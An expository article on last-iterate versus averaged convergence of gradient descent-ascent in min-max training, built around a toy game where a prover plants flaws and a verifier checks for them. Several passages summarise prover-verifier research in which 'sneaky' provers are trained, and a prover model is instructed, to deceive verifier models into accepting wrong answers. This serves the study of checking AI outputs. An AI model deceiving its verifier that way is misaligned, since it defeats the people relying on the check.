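# Last-iterate and averaged convergence in gradient-based min-max training

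## The training game and four ways to say that it has converged

Min-max training trains two machine-learning models by having them compete over a single number. One model adjusts its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its behaviour, to make the number small, while the other adjusts its own to make it large. Researchers write the problem as min over x, max over y of f(x, y), where x is the first player's parameters, y is the second player's, and f is the objective they share. One player's gain is the other's loss, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. The natural goal of training is an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Whether training reaches an equilibrium depends a good deal on how convergence is defined, because the models saved at the last step may be far from equilibrium while the average over all the steps is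 close to it.

The best-known example of min-max training is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced. In a GAN, a generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates whether a given sample came from the training data or from the generator. Adversarial training of classifiers has the same form. In the version described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), an attacker alters each input within fixed limits to raise the classifier's error, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters to keep the error on the altered inputs low.

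A more recent use is the training of verifiers, models that judge whether an answer is correct. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set a verifier against a more powerful prover that argues for a fixed answer, right or wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with language models and grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts when it plays the "helpful" role, and for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts when it plays the "sneaky" role. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives these two roles to "translators", which turn an answer into a proof that the verifier can check. In all three papers, a helpful prover and a good verifier have aligned objectives,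 so the min-max part of the game is the contest between the verifier and the deceptive prover.

Both players learn by gradient steps. The gradient of f with respect to x gives the direction in which a small change of x raises f fastest, so the minimising player moves a short way against it, while the maximising player moves along the gradient with respect to y. The method's name is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). Write x(t) and y(t) for the players' parameters after step t; such a pair is an iterate. With a step size η, the simultaneous form of GDA is

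x(t+1) = x(t) − η · ∂f/∂x,  y(t+1) = y(t) + η · ∂f/∂y,

with both gradients taken at the old pair (x(t), y(t)). In the alternating form the first player moves, and the second player then takes its gradient at (x(t+1), y(t)), so that it responds to a move its opponent has already made. If a step would carry a player outside its permitted range, say to a probability above 1, the player goes to the nearest permitted value instead. Language-model training usually alternates in much larger units. In each round Kirchner and colleagues first trained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then trained the prover against that verifier.

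### The checking game

A game with one number per player is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose that every solution the prover writes contains one flaw, of kind A or kind B, and that the verifier has time to look for only one kind. The prover plants flaw A with probability p and otherwise flaw B. The verifier looks for A with probability q and otherwise for B. The prover fools the verifier whenever the verifier looks for the wrong kind, which happens at the rate

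p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

We measure both probabilities from one half, as x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, so x and y each lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The fooled rate is then 1/2 − 2xy. The shared objective is f(x, y) = 2xy, the amount by which the verifier's catch rate exceeds one half. The prover picks x to minimize f, which raises the fooled rate, and the verifier picks y to maximize f.

Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) analyse the same game, with the payoffs doubled, in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*. They start with a prover that plants flaw A three-quarters of the time (x = 0.25) and a verifier that looks for A half the time (y = 0). With η = 0.1, the prover's gradient is 2y = 0, so it stays where it is. The verifier's gradient is 2x = 0.5, so it moves to y = 0.05 and looks for A slightly more often. At the next step, the prover plants A less often, moving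 to x = 0.24, and the verifier moves further towards A, to y = 0.10 under simultaneous updates and y = 0.098 under alternating ones.

No pair of fixed habits is stable in this game. If the verifier always looks for A, the prover should always plant B; then the verifier should switch to B, and the prover back to A. Stability needs mixed strategies, in which a player draws its action at random with chosen probabilities. A pair (x*, y*) is an equilibrium when

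f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every permitted x and y,

so that the verifier cannot raise f alone and the prover cannot lower it alone. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such a pair once the players may mix. In the checking game the only one is x = y = 0. As soon as y is positive the prover does best at x = −1/2, to which the verifier's best reply is y = −1/2, and so the pair was no equilibrium; the same argument rules out a negative y, and a nonzero x with y = 0 gives the verifier a reason to move. At equilibrium both players toss fair coins and the prover fools the verifier half the time. No strategy does better for a verifier that can check only one thing.

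Anil and colleagues also consider games in which the players choose in order. If the verifier commits first and the prover then makes its best reply, a stable outcome is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. They proved that in their game, reaching such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a sound and complete checking protocol, provided the problem appears only after the verifier has committed. When the players choose simultaneously, reaching an equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient, because a verifier that ignores the prover can also be part of one. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide in the checking game, where a verifier that commits first also chooses y = 0.

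### Distance from equilibrium

The usual measure of how far a pair is from equilibrium is the duality gap,

Gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) describes the duality gap as the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. The gap is never negative, and it equals zero exactly at equilibrium. If it is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

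For the checking game the calculation takes two lines. Against a prover at x, the verifier's best reply is y′ = 1/2 or −1/2, whichever has the sign of x, and this gives f = |x|. Against a verifier at y, the prover's best reply has the opposite sign to y and gives f = −|y|. So

Gap(x, y) = |x| + |y|.

Of the two terms, |x| is the amount by which the prover's strategy falls short of its equilibrium guarantee, and |y| is the verifier's shortfall. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) gives the general version of this split.

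Someone who plans to use the verifier and discard the prover cares about the second term. The relevant number is the worst-case fooled rate: how often the prover that is best against a fixed verifier fools it. Putting the prover's best reply into 1/2 − 2xy gives

worst-case fooled rate = 1/2 + |y|.

A small gap guarantees a good verifier, since |y| cannot exceed the gap. The verifier may still be good when the gap is large, because all of the gap may come from the prover's side.

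The fooled rate that a developer observes during training is a different quantity. If the prover is at x = 0, the observed rate is exactly one half whatever the verifier does. A verifier that always looks for A then has the same observed rate as a perfect one, even though a prover planting B would fool it every time. Real evaluations have a similar problem. In a stress test in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a prover model received the correct answer to a hard science question and argued for a wrong one. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%), and in 18 of 198 (9.1%) when the prover also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep up a convincing defence. The paper states that these rates cover two particular deceptive strategies and do not estimate a bound over all such strategies. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers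 with three kinds of separately trained sneaky prover, and noted that there is no simple way to test robustness to every sneaky prover of the same model family.

The gap is hard to compute for large models because each of its two terms is an optimisation problem. It can also be infinite. If x and y in the checking game could be any real numbers, the verifier could improve its reply to a nonzero x without limit, so the gap would be infinite. Neural network parameters range over an unbounded space, so *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) names the squared length of the joint gradient, defined below, as the standard measure for unbounded problems.

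### Regret and monotonicity

Regret measures a player's whole history. It is the difference between how the player did over T rounds and how the best single fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have done against the same opponent moves. For the verifier,

Reg(T) = max over y′ of Σ f(x(t), y′) − Σ f(x(t), y(t)),

with both sums running from t = 1 to T; the prover's regret is the mirror image.

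A verifier can have low regret over a whole run even if the right prover could fool it in every round. Suppose a verifier looks for A in odd rounds and for B in even rounds. A prover that has noticed the pattern fools it in all 100 of 100 rounds, while any fixed strategy would have failed in only 50, so the verifier's regret is 50. Against a prover that tosses a fair coin, the same verifier fails about half the time, as any fixed strategy would, so its expected regret is zero even though its worst-case fooled rate is 100% in every round.

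Convergence guarantees also need conditions on f, most commonly that f is convex-concave. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. We call f convex-concave if it is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. The checking game is convex-concave because the graph of 2xy is a straight line in each variable when the other is fixed.

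The same condition has a form that treats both players at once. Write z = (x, y) and collect the gradients into a joint gradient field,

F(z) = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y),

with the minus sign there because the second player climbs. Simultaneous GDA is then the single rule z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)). The field is monotone if, for any two points z and w,

⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. If f is convex-concave, F is monotone. It is strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ‖z − w‖² for some fixed μ > 0. The geometric meaning is easiest to see with infinitely small steps. Let two copies of the game start from z and w and follow −F. Monotonicity means that the distance between the copies never grows, and strong monotonicity that it shrinks at an exponential rate. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality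 Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, build the field from each player's own loss, which extends the idea to GANs whose two losses do not sum to zero.

In the checking game, F(z) = (2y, −2x), and the inner product is zero for every pair of points z and w. The game is therefore monotone but not strongly monotone. If w is the equilibrium, the players' distance from it stays constant in the limit of small steps, so they can circle it. Adding (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to f mildly penalizes each player for straying from a fair coin. The inner product then equals μ‖z − w‖², which makes the game strongly monotone.

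### Last, average, best and random iterates

A training run of T steps produces a sequence of pairs z(1), …, z(T), and a claim that the run "converged" may refer to any of four quantities. An invented four-step run in the checking game shows how they differ. Its pairs (x, y) are (0.40, 0), (0.10, 0.25), (−0.10, 0.05) and (−0.40, −0.30), with duality gaps of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.70. Below, z̄(T) is the mean of all T pairs, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the models at some step.

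| Notion | What must go to zero as T grows | What a developer would be using | Value in the invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | Gap(z(T)) | the final checkpoint | 0.70 |
| Average iterate | Gap(z̄(T)) | an average over all of training | 0 |
| Best iterate | the smallest Gap(z(t)) for t up to T | a checkpoint selected for its small gap | 0.15 |
| Random iterate | (1/T) Σ Gap(z(t)) | an arbitrary checkpoint | 0.40 |

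The average is perfect here even though none of the four pairs is, because their errors cancel. Finding the best iterate requires measuring the gap at every checkpoint, and the pair with the smallest gap need not contain the best verifier. Here the third pair has the smallest gap, but its verifier has a worst-case fooled rate of 55%. The verifier in the first pair is already at y = 0, with a worst-case rate of 50%, and that pair's gap of 0.40 comes entirely from the prover.

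Three of the notions can be ordered by strength, as Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) set out in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*. A guarantee for the last iterate at every T implies one for the random iterate, which implies one for the best iterate, since the smallest gap cannot exceed the mean gap. The convergence rates can differ greatly. Cai and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm, on two-by-two games whose equilibrium uses both actions of each player. The best iterate's gap falls at least as fast as a constant times T^(−1/6) in all of these games, but no bound for the random iterate that holds across all of them can shrink faster than order 1/log T.

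The average iterate is separate from this ordering. In a convex-concave game, the gap of the average is at most the average of the gaps, so a random-iterate guarantee also holds for the average. A guarantee for the average does not carry over to the individual iterates, as the invented run shows.

Which notion of convergence matters depends on how the strategies will be used. The goal in solving a game such as poker is a strategy to play afterwards, so the average is enough. Zhang is concerned with players that are already in use while they learn, so every current strategy has to be sound. A developer who saves and deploys the final checkpoint relies on the last iterate.

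Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, point out that in a game with many equilibria, players whose last-iterate gap goes to zero approach the set of equilibria but may keep drifting along it without settling on one. The checking game has a single equilibrium, so if the last iterate's gap goes to zero there, the players converge to that equilibrium. Whether training has converged in this game therefore depends on which of the four notions is used. Nan and colleagues proved that with alternating updates from the starting point above, the last iterate's gap stays bounded away from zero for every fixed step size, while the gap of the average falls in proportion to 1/T for small enough steps.

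## Why gradient descent-ascent circles or spirals outward

The last iterate stays away from equilibrium in the checking game because the two players' gradients never point towards it. The simplest game with this property is f(x, y) = xy, where x and y can be any real numbers and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The checking game is this game with doubled payoffs and limits on x and y. The minimising player moves against ∂f/∂x = y and the maximising player moves along ∂f/∂y = x, so a pair at (x, y) moves in the direction (−y, x), which is always at right angles to the line joining the pair to the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the pair therefore circles the equilibrium at a constant distance.

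In the checking game, this motion makes the players overshoot. When a prover that began by favouring flaw A returns to choosing A and B with equal probability, the verifier favours A most strongly. The prover therefore goes on to favour B, and the verifier then starts shifting back towards B.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Actual training takes steps of some size h, and it matters whether the players move together or take turns. A simultaneous step sends (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx). The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

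(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms −2hxy and 2hxy cancel. The distance grows at every step, as Gidel and colleagues point out, so the pair spirals outward. Each step follows the tangent to the circle through the current pair, and every other point on a tangent lies outside the circle. Smaller steps only slow the spiral: the number of steps needed to double the distance is proportional to 1/h².

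Unequal step sizes do not help either. If the minimiser uses α and the maximiser β, a simultaneous update multiplies every area in the plane by 1 + αβ. This factor is at least 1 when the step sizes are non-negative, so areas never shrink and the update cannot bring a whole region of starting points to the equilibrium. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) use this argument in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* and prove that GDA fails in every bilinear game whenever the step sizes are non-negative, or equal for the two players, or constant over time. A game is bilinear if its objective is linear in each player's variables when the other's are fixed.

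A schedule that meets none of those three conditions can still converge. Suppose the minimiser takes a step of size h while the maximiser takes one of size −h, which worsens its own objective, and they swap signs on the next step. Together, the two updates take (x, y) to ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y), so for h below 1 every pair of steps brings the players closer to equilibrium. Shugart and Altschuler used this idea to build convergent schedules for general convex-concave problems, but their guarantee in that setting covers the best iterate, not the last.

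Taking turns removes the spiral but leaves the circling. Write x⁺ = x − hy for the minimiser's move and y⁺ = y + hx⁺ for the maximiser's reply. Then

(x⁺)² − x² = (x⁺ − x)(x⁺ + x) = −hy(x⁺ + x),
(y⁺)² − y² = (y⁺ − y)(y⁺ + y) = hx⁺(y⁺ + y).

The right-hand sides add up to hx⁺y⁺ − hxy, so the step does not change x² + y² − hxy. For h below 2, the curves on which this quantity is constant are ellipses around the equilibrium, so the pair stays on the ellipse it started on.

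Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved the general version, for payoffs given by any matrix, in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Their cross term has a plus sign because their maximiser moves first. They also showed that alternating updates preserve volume. When only one player moves, the update slides points along parallel lines, which changes the shape of a region but not its size. Alternating GDA is the same as the leapfrog method, which physicists use to compute planetary orbits because it nearly conserves energy over long periods. Simultaneous GDA corresponds to Euler's method, whose small errors all push the orbit outward.

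### The checking game with step size 0.05

The checking game has f = 2xy, so a step size of η = 0.05 gives h = 0.1. Each simultaneous step rotates the pair by arctan(0.1), about 5.7 degrees, so a full lap takes about 63 steps. The squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% a step, so the distance grows by 37% a lap. A run that starts with the prover at x = 0.1 and the verifier at a fair coin reaches a distance of 0.5 after about 324 steps, a little over five laps.

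The limits on probabilities first take effect at step 329, when the verifier's update would take y to 0.504 and the limit holds it at 0.5. The limits stop the outward spiral, but the pair keeps circling. It settles into laps of about 64 steps that touch all four sides of the permitted square and stay between 0.50 and about 0.53 from equilibrium. During each lap the verifier goes from always looking for A, through looking for A or B with equal probability, to always looking for B, and back again. Its worst-case fooled rate rises from 50% to 100% and falls back twice a lap. The final checkpoint could hold any of these verifiers, depending on when training stops.

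Alternating updates from the same starting point never reach the limits. The distance stays between 0.098 and 0.103 throughout training, and the verifier's worst-case fooled rate moves between 50% and 60%. This verifier is much better, but only because the run started close to equilibrium, and more training does not improve it.

An alternating run that starts further from the equilibrium can hit the boundary of the permitted strategies, which shrinks its orbit. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, tracked a quantity similar to x² + y² − hxy in the game of rock-paper-scissors. It fell whenever the players hit the boundary. Once the orbit was small enough to fit inside, the quantity stopped falling and the players kept cycling around the equilibrium without touching the boundary again.

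### Recurrence in zero-sum games

The circling is not peculiar to gradient steps or to games with two actions. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that it occurs for a large family of learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. A player using such a rule keeps a score for each action, equal to the total payoff that the action would have earned against the opponent's play so far. Write s for the list of scores. The player then uses the mixed strategy w that maximises

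⟨s, w⟩ − R(w),

where R, the regularizer, is a convex penalty that keeps the player from jumping straight to the action with the highest score. Taking R to be half the squared length of w gives a form of gradient ascent. Taking it to be the negative entropy of w gives multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Their theorem concerns these rules in continuous time. If a two-player zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium, where both players use all their actions, then all starting points except a set of zero volume are recurrent, meaning that the players return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began. This holds even if the two players use different regularizers.

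The proof has two main parts. One is that the motion preserves volume in the space of scores. Each player's scores change at a rate that depends only on what the opponent is doing, not on the player's own scores. A cloud of starting points therefore changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, so it cannot shrink to a point.

The other part is a conserved quantity. Let w* be a player's equilibrium strategy and let R*(s) be the largest value of ⟨s, w⟩ − R(w) over all mixed strategies w. Add up R*(s) − ⟨s, w*⟩ over the two players and call the total G. The rate of change of G is the sum of the players' current payoffs minus the sum of what their equilibrium strategies would earn against the opponent's current strategy. The current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium payoffs also cancel, because a fully mixed equilibrium strategy earns the same amount whatever the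 opponent does. So G never changes, which keeps the differences between a player's scores bounded. Only these differences matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the strategy unchanged. In the checking game, if each player's penalty is half the square of its distance from a fair coin, G equals (x² + y²)/2 while neither player is at a limit, which is half the squared radius of the circle.

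Poincaré's recurrence theorem (1890) completes the argument. A small cloud of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves through a bounded space, so if we record the cloud at regular intervals, two of the recorded clouds must eventually overlap. Running the motion backwards from that overlap shows that some later cloud overlaps the original one, so some points have returned to the region where they started.

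The theorem establishes only a return to near the starting point because trajectories in larger games need not form closed loops. An objective of the form xᵀAy, where A is a matrix, splits after a change of coordinates into separate copies of the game xy, each rotating at its own speed. If those speeds are unrelated, the rotations may never all return to their starting points at the same time.

The regularizer affects the shape of the orbit. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) compares entropy with a squared penalty in Matching Pennies, a two-action game with the same structure as the checking game. With entropy, the orbit always stays away from the pure strategies, but in the example with a squared penalty it reaches them infinitely often.

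Steps of finite size tend to push the players outward. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) generalises the tangent argument. Suppose the continuous motion conserves some energy, and the points below any given energy level form a convex set. A simultaneous step then follows a tangent to such a set and cannot land inside it, so the energy never falls. Random sampling does not prevent the outward movement either. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the players' strategies are almost always arbitrarily close to the boundary, even though the equilibrium is fully mixed.

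### Games in which play does settle

If a game has no fully mixed equilibrium, some actions are not used at equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that the probabilities of these actions go to zero and that G falls as this happens. The players keep circling among the remaining actions. They settle on a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player always takes the same action.

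A change to the checking game produces such a case. Suppose flaw B is so crude that the verifier catches it at least 80% of the time, even when looking for A. Flaw A is subtle, and the verifier catches it half the time when looking for it and never otherwise. The prover now does better with A whatever the verifier does, so the verifier's best reply is to look for A. Each player's gradient ends up pushing steadily in one direction, and training stops with the prover using A and the verifier looking for it. The circling in the original game depends on each player needing to be unpredictable.

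With finite steps, the useless actions may not disappear smoothly. In 2025 experiments by Nan and colleagues on a random game with three actions per player, alternating GDA approached the strategies that use only the worthwhile actions but sometimes moved away after reaching them, even late in the run.

Strong monotonicity also makes GDA converge, provided that the steps are small enough. Take the checking game with the penalty terms (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² from the previous section. A simultaneous step of size 0.05 now multiplies the squared distance by

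(1 − 0.05μ)² + 0.01.

The 0.01 is the outward push from the rotation, and the other term is the inward pull of the penalty. The pull is larger once μ exceeds about 0.1. At μ = 0.5 the squared distance falls by nearly 4% a step, whereas without the penalty it rose by 1%. With a weaker penalty the players would need smaller steps to converge, because reducing the step size shrinks the push quadratically but the pull only linearly.

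### Low regret without settling

Players who circle forever can still have very low regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that a player following one of their continuous-time rules has total regret below a fixed constant, no matter how long the game lasts or what the opponent does. The constant is the difference between the regularizer's largest and smallest values, which is 1/8 in the checking game with the squared penalty above.

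Over one lap of the circle, the prover leans towards A for half the lap and equally far towards B for the other half, so any fixed verifier strategy does exactly as well as a fair coin on average. The circling verifier also breaks even, because xy is positive for two quarters of the lap and negative for the other two. Its regret over the lap is therefore zero, even though at most moments a prover chosen to exploit it would fool it more than half the time. The averaged strategies do benefit from low regret, because averaging cancels the rotation.

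Regret can stay low even when fixed step sizes drive the players outward. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient descent in two-by-two games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. In its version, each player's running scores can grow without limit, and only the strategy played is projected onto the set of valid strategies. In the checking run above, the player instead projects the stored value at every step. After a finite number of steps, at least one player is always using a pure strategy, so the pair never comes near equilibrium again. Yet total regret over T steps grows only in proportion to √T.

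The bound on each player's regret grows only as about √T over T steps because the laps get longer. Each lap adds a roughly constant amount to the energy of the scores, and a lap's length is proportional to that energy, so k laps take on the order of k² steps. A run of T steps therefore contains about √T laps. In each lap a player changes its strategy on only a few steps, and only those steps add to the bound. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, 2025) gives a √T bound for gradient descent in some larger games, for almost all symmetric starting strategies and a sufficiently large fixed step size.

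Alternation lowers regret further. Bailey and colleagues showed that in unconstrained games, a player using alternating gradient steps has bounded regret against any opponent. They also proved that two such players cycle in this setting. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) gives a rule for players who take turns choosing among d actions. Its regret is at most 8 log d over any number of rounds, counting each strategy against the opponent's moves both before and after it. This bound guarantees that the averaged strategies approach equilibrium. Even bounded regret is therefore no evidence that the last iterate has converged.

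### Learning the mean of a Gaussian

The same rotation appears in a small GAN that Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, used as a test case. The data come from a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean v = (3, 4), and the generator has to learn v. It draws noise z centred on zero and outputs z + θ, so it succeeds when θ = v. The discriminator gives a point x the score ⟨w, x⟩. The game is a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator tries to make the average score of real data exceed that of generated data by as much as possible. On average over the noise, the objective is

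⟨w, v − θ⟩,

which the generator minimises over θ and the discriminator maximises over w. The only equilibrium is θ = v and w = 0, where the generator is right and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

A simultaneous gradient step adds η(v − θ) to the discriminator's weights w and ηw to the generator's parameters θ. In terms of the generator's error, θ − v, each coordinate is a copy of the game xy. Without limits on the weights, the players diverge. When Daskalakis and colleagues clipped the discriminator's weights at 10, the players ended up cycling around the equilibrium. They used exact averages instead of random samples, so noise cannot have caused the cycling.

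They then tried several common remedies. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. A gradient penalty, which replaced the clipping, adds to the discriminator's loss when the slope of its score differs from 1. In some runs, the discriminator also took 15 steps for every generator step. These changes narrowed the cycle, but none removed it. The cycle narrowed most in the runs with extra discriminator steps, but those runs also used momentum and the penalty, so they do not isolate the effect of the extra steps. An optimistic update, which uses a prediction of the opponent's next gradient, did reach v in the basic version of the example.

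The form of the penalty explains part of the failure. In this example the slope of the discriminator's score is w, so the penalty pulls w towards length 1, but w = 0 at the equilibrium. The generator stops moving only when w = 0, and there the penalty pushes the discriminator away again, so there is no point at which both players stay still.

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reached a matching conclusion with an even smaller model, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with slope ψ. Simultaneous training moves the pair (θ, ψ) outward at every step size. Training converges with penalties that pull the slope towards 0, but not always with the penalty that pulls it towards 1.

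Near the equilibrium, the gradient for ψ depends on θ and hardly at all on ψ, so several discriminator steps in a row act like one longer step. Mescheder and colleagues found that, with alternating updates, these extra steps to a first approximation neither pull (θ, ψ) toward the equilibrium nor push it away, until the combined step becomes too large and training becomes unstable. Similarly, in the checking game, ten verifier updates against an unchanged prover equal one update ten times as long, as long as the verifier is away from its limits.

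The Dirac-GAN is a deliberately difficult case because its real data occupy a single point. Mescheder and colleagues describe an instability that arises when data lie on a thin surface within the space of possible outputs, as images probably do. Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges locally, under some further conditions, when the data are spread through the whole space. Changing the loss function is not enough to avoid the problem. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) applies a newer loss, which scores real and generated samples against each other, to the same one-point example. Without regularization, training still circles the equilibrium without reaching it.

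## Why the average converges, and when it does not

When players circle an equilibrium, the average of their strategies lies near the centre. More generally, if both players of a convex-concave game have low regret, their averaged strategies have a small duality gap, whatever path they took. This result depends on several conditions, which plain gradient descent-ascent can violate so badly that the average moves away from equilibrium along with the iterates.

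### From low regret to a small gap

Let x̄ and ȳ be the means of x(1), …, x(T) and of y(1), …, y(T). The gap of this averaged pair is

Gap(x̄, ȳ) = max over y′ of f(x̄, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, ȳ).

A convex function's value at the mean of several points is at most the mean of its values at those points. Since f is convex in x, f(x̄, y′) ≤ (1/T) Σ f(x(t), y′). Since f is concave in y, the inequality for the other term runs the opposite way: f(x′, ȳ) ≥ (1/T) Σ f(x′, y(t)). Together they give

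Gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (1/T) [max over y′ of Σ f(x(t), y′) − min over x′ of Σ f(x′, y(t))].

Now subtract and add Σ f(x(t), y(t)), the total over the strategies that the players actually used. The bracket becomes

[max over y′ of Σ f(x(t), y′) − Σ f(x(t), y(t))] + [Σ f(x(t), y(t)) − min over x′ of Σ f(x′, y(t))],

which is the maximising player's regret plus the minimising player's regret. Therefore

Gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (Reg_x(T) + Reg_y(T)) / T.

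*Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization* (2024) uses the same decomposition for gradients estimated from random samples. In a bilinear game such as the checking game, f at the mean equals the mean of f, so the inequality becomes an equality.

Only the sum of the regrets matters for the averages. The verifier in the first section switched between A and B every round. Against a prover that had learned this pattern, its regret was 50 over 100 rounds. The prover's regret was −50, because it fooled the verifier 100 times and any fixed strategy would have fooled it only 50 times. The regrets sum to zero, and both players' averages are fair coins.

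Low regret for one player is not enough for the averaged pair to approach equilibrium. Suppose the prover always plants flaw A and the verifier always looks for A. The verifier has no regret, but the prover has a regret of 1 per round, because planting B would have fooled the verifier every time. The averaged pair therefore has a gap of 1, the largest possible in this game. A verifier's good record against a weak prover does not guarantee that the averaged verifier will do well against a stronger one.

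Convexity in each player's own variable is also essential. For example, suppose the objective is f = (x² − 1)², which depends only on x, and the minimiser spends half its steps at x = 1 and half at x = −1. Every step achieves the lowest possible value, zero, so the minimiser has no regret, but its average is x = 0, where f = 1. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition in their weights, so Daskalakis and colleagues looked for training rules whose last iterate converges.

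### The regret of gradient steps

Projected gradient steps have low regret if the permitted set is convex and bounded. Let D be the largest distance between two of the minimiser's permitted points, G the largest length of its gradient, and g(t) the gradient at step t. Because the set is convex, moving a player back to the nearest permitted point never takes it further from any permitted point x′. So

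‖x(t+1) − x′‖² ≤ ‖x(t) − x′‖² − 2η⟨g(t), x(t) − x′⟩ + η²‖g(t)‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, which gives

f(x(t), y(t)) − f(x′, y(t)) ≤ ⟨g(t), x(t) − x′⟩.

Substitute this into the line above, rearrange, and add up over all T steps. The squared distances cancel in successive pairs, leaving only the initial one, which is at most D², and a final one that we can drop. The result is

Reg_x(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

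The first term is large when the steps are small, because the player takes a long time to reach a good strategy, and the second is large when the steps are large, because the player overreacts to each gradient. The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), where the bound is DG√T. The maximising player has a bound of the same form, so the gap of the average falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/√T.

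In the checking game, each player's range has length 1 and its gradient is never longer than 1, so D = G = 1. Running 400 steps with η = 0.05 guarantees an average gap of at most 0.1, so the averaged verifier's worst-case fooled rate is at most 60%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 51% with this bound takes 40,000 steps of size 0.005. If the step size stays at 0.05, the bound on the gap is 20/T + 0.05, which stays above 0.05 however long training lasts.

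Gidel and colleagues give the corresponding bound when each gradient comes from a random batch of data. The expected gap of the average is at most

R²/(2ηT) + η(M² + σ²)/2,

where R is the largest distance between two permitted pairs, M² bounds the expected squared length of the sampled gradient, and σ² bounds its variance. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t give the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, so a developer need not fix the length of the run in advance. The best constant still depends on distances that the developer may not know. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, presents "parameter-free" rules that come close to the best bound without this information, by treating prediction as a series of bets.

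### Freund and Schapire's argument

Daskalakis and colleagues credit the 1/√T result to Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The argument already appears in a conference paper by the same two researchers. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, let a learner play a matrix game repeatedly using multiplicative weights. With n actions and losses between 0 and 1, the learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most

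√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

Their opponent sees the learner's mixed strategy in every round and plays its best reply. No fixed strategy could have done better, so the opponent's regret is at most zero, and the learner's regret alone bounds the gap. When a verifier is the learner in the checking game, n = 2, and the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.038. The averaged verifier then has a worst-case fooled rate of at most 53.8%, even though it faced the most damaging prover in every round.

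Freund and Schapire used the argument to give a short proof of von Neumann's theorem. The bound forces the gap to shrink to zero, which could not happen if moving second gave a player a real advantage in a zero-sum game. The same steps can also approximately solve large games. The learner's average strategy is close to optimal for a player that must commit first. The opponent's average is also close to optimal, and it mixes at most T actions, no matter how many the game has.

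### Faster rates for the average

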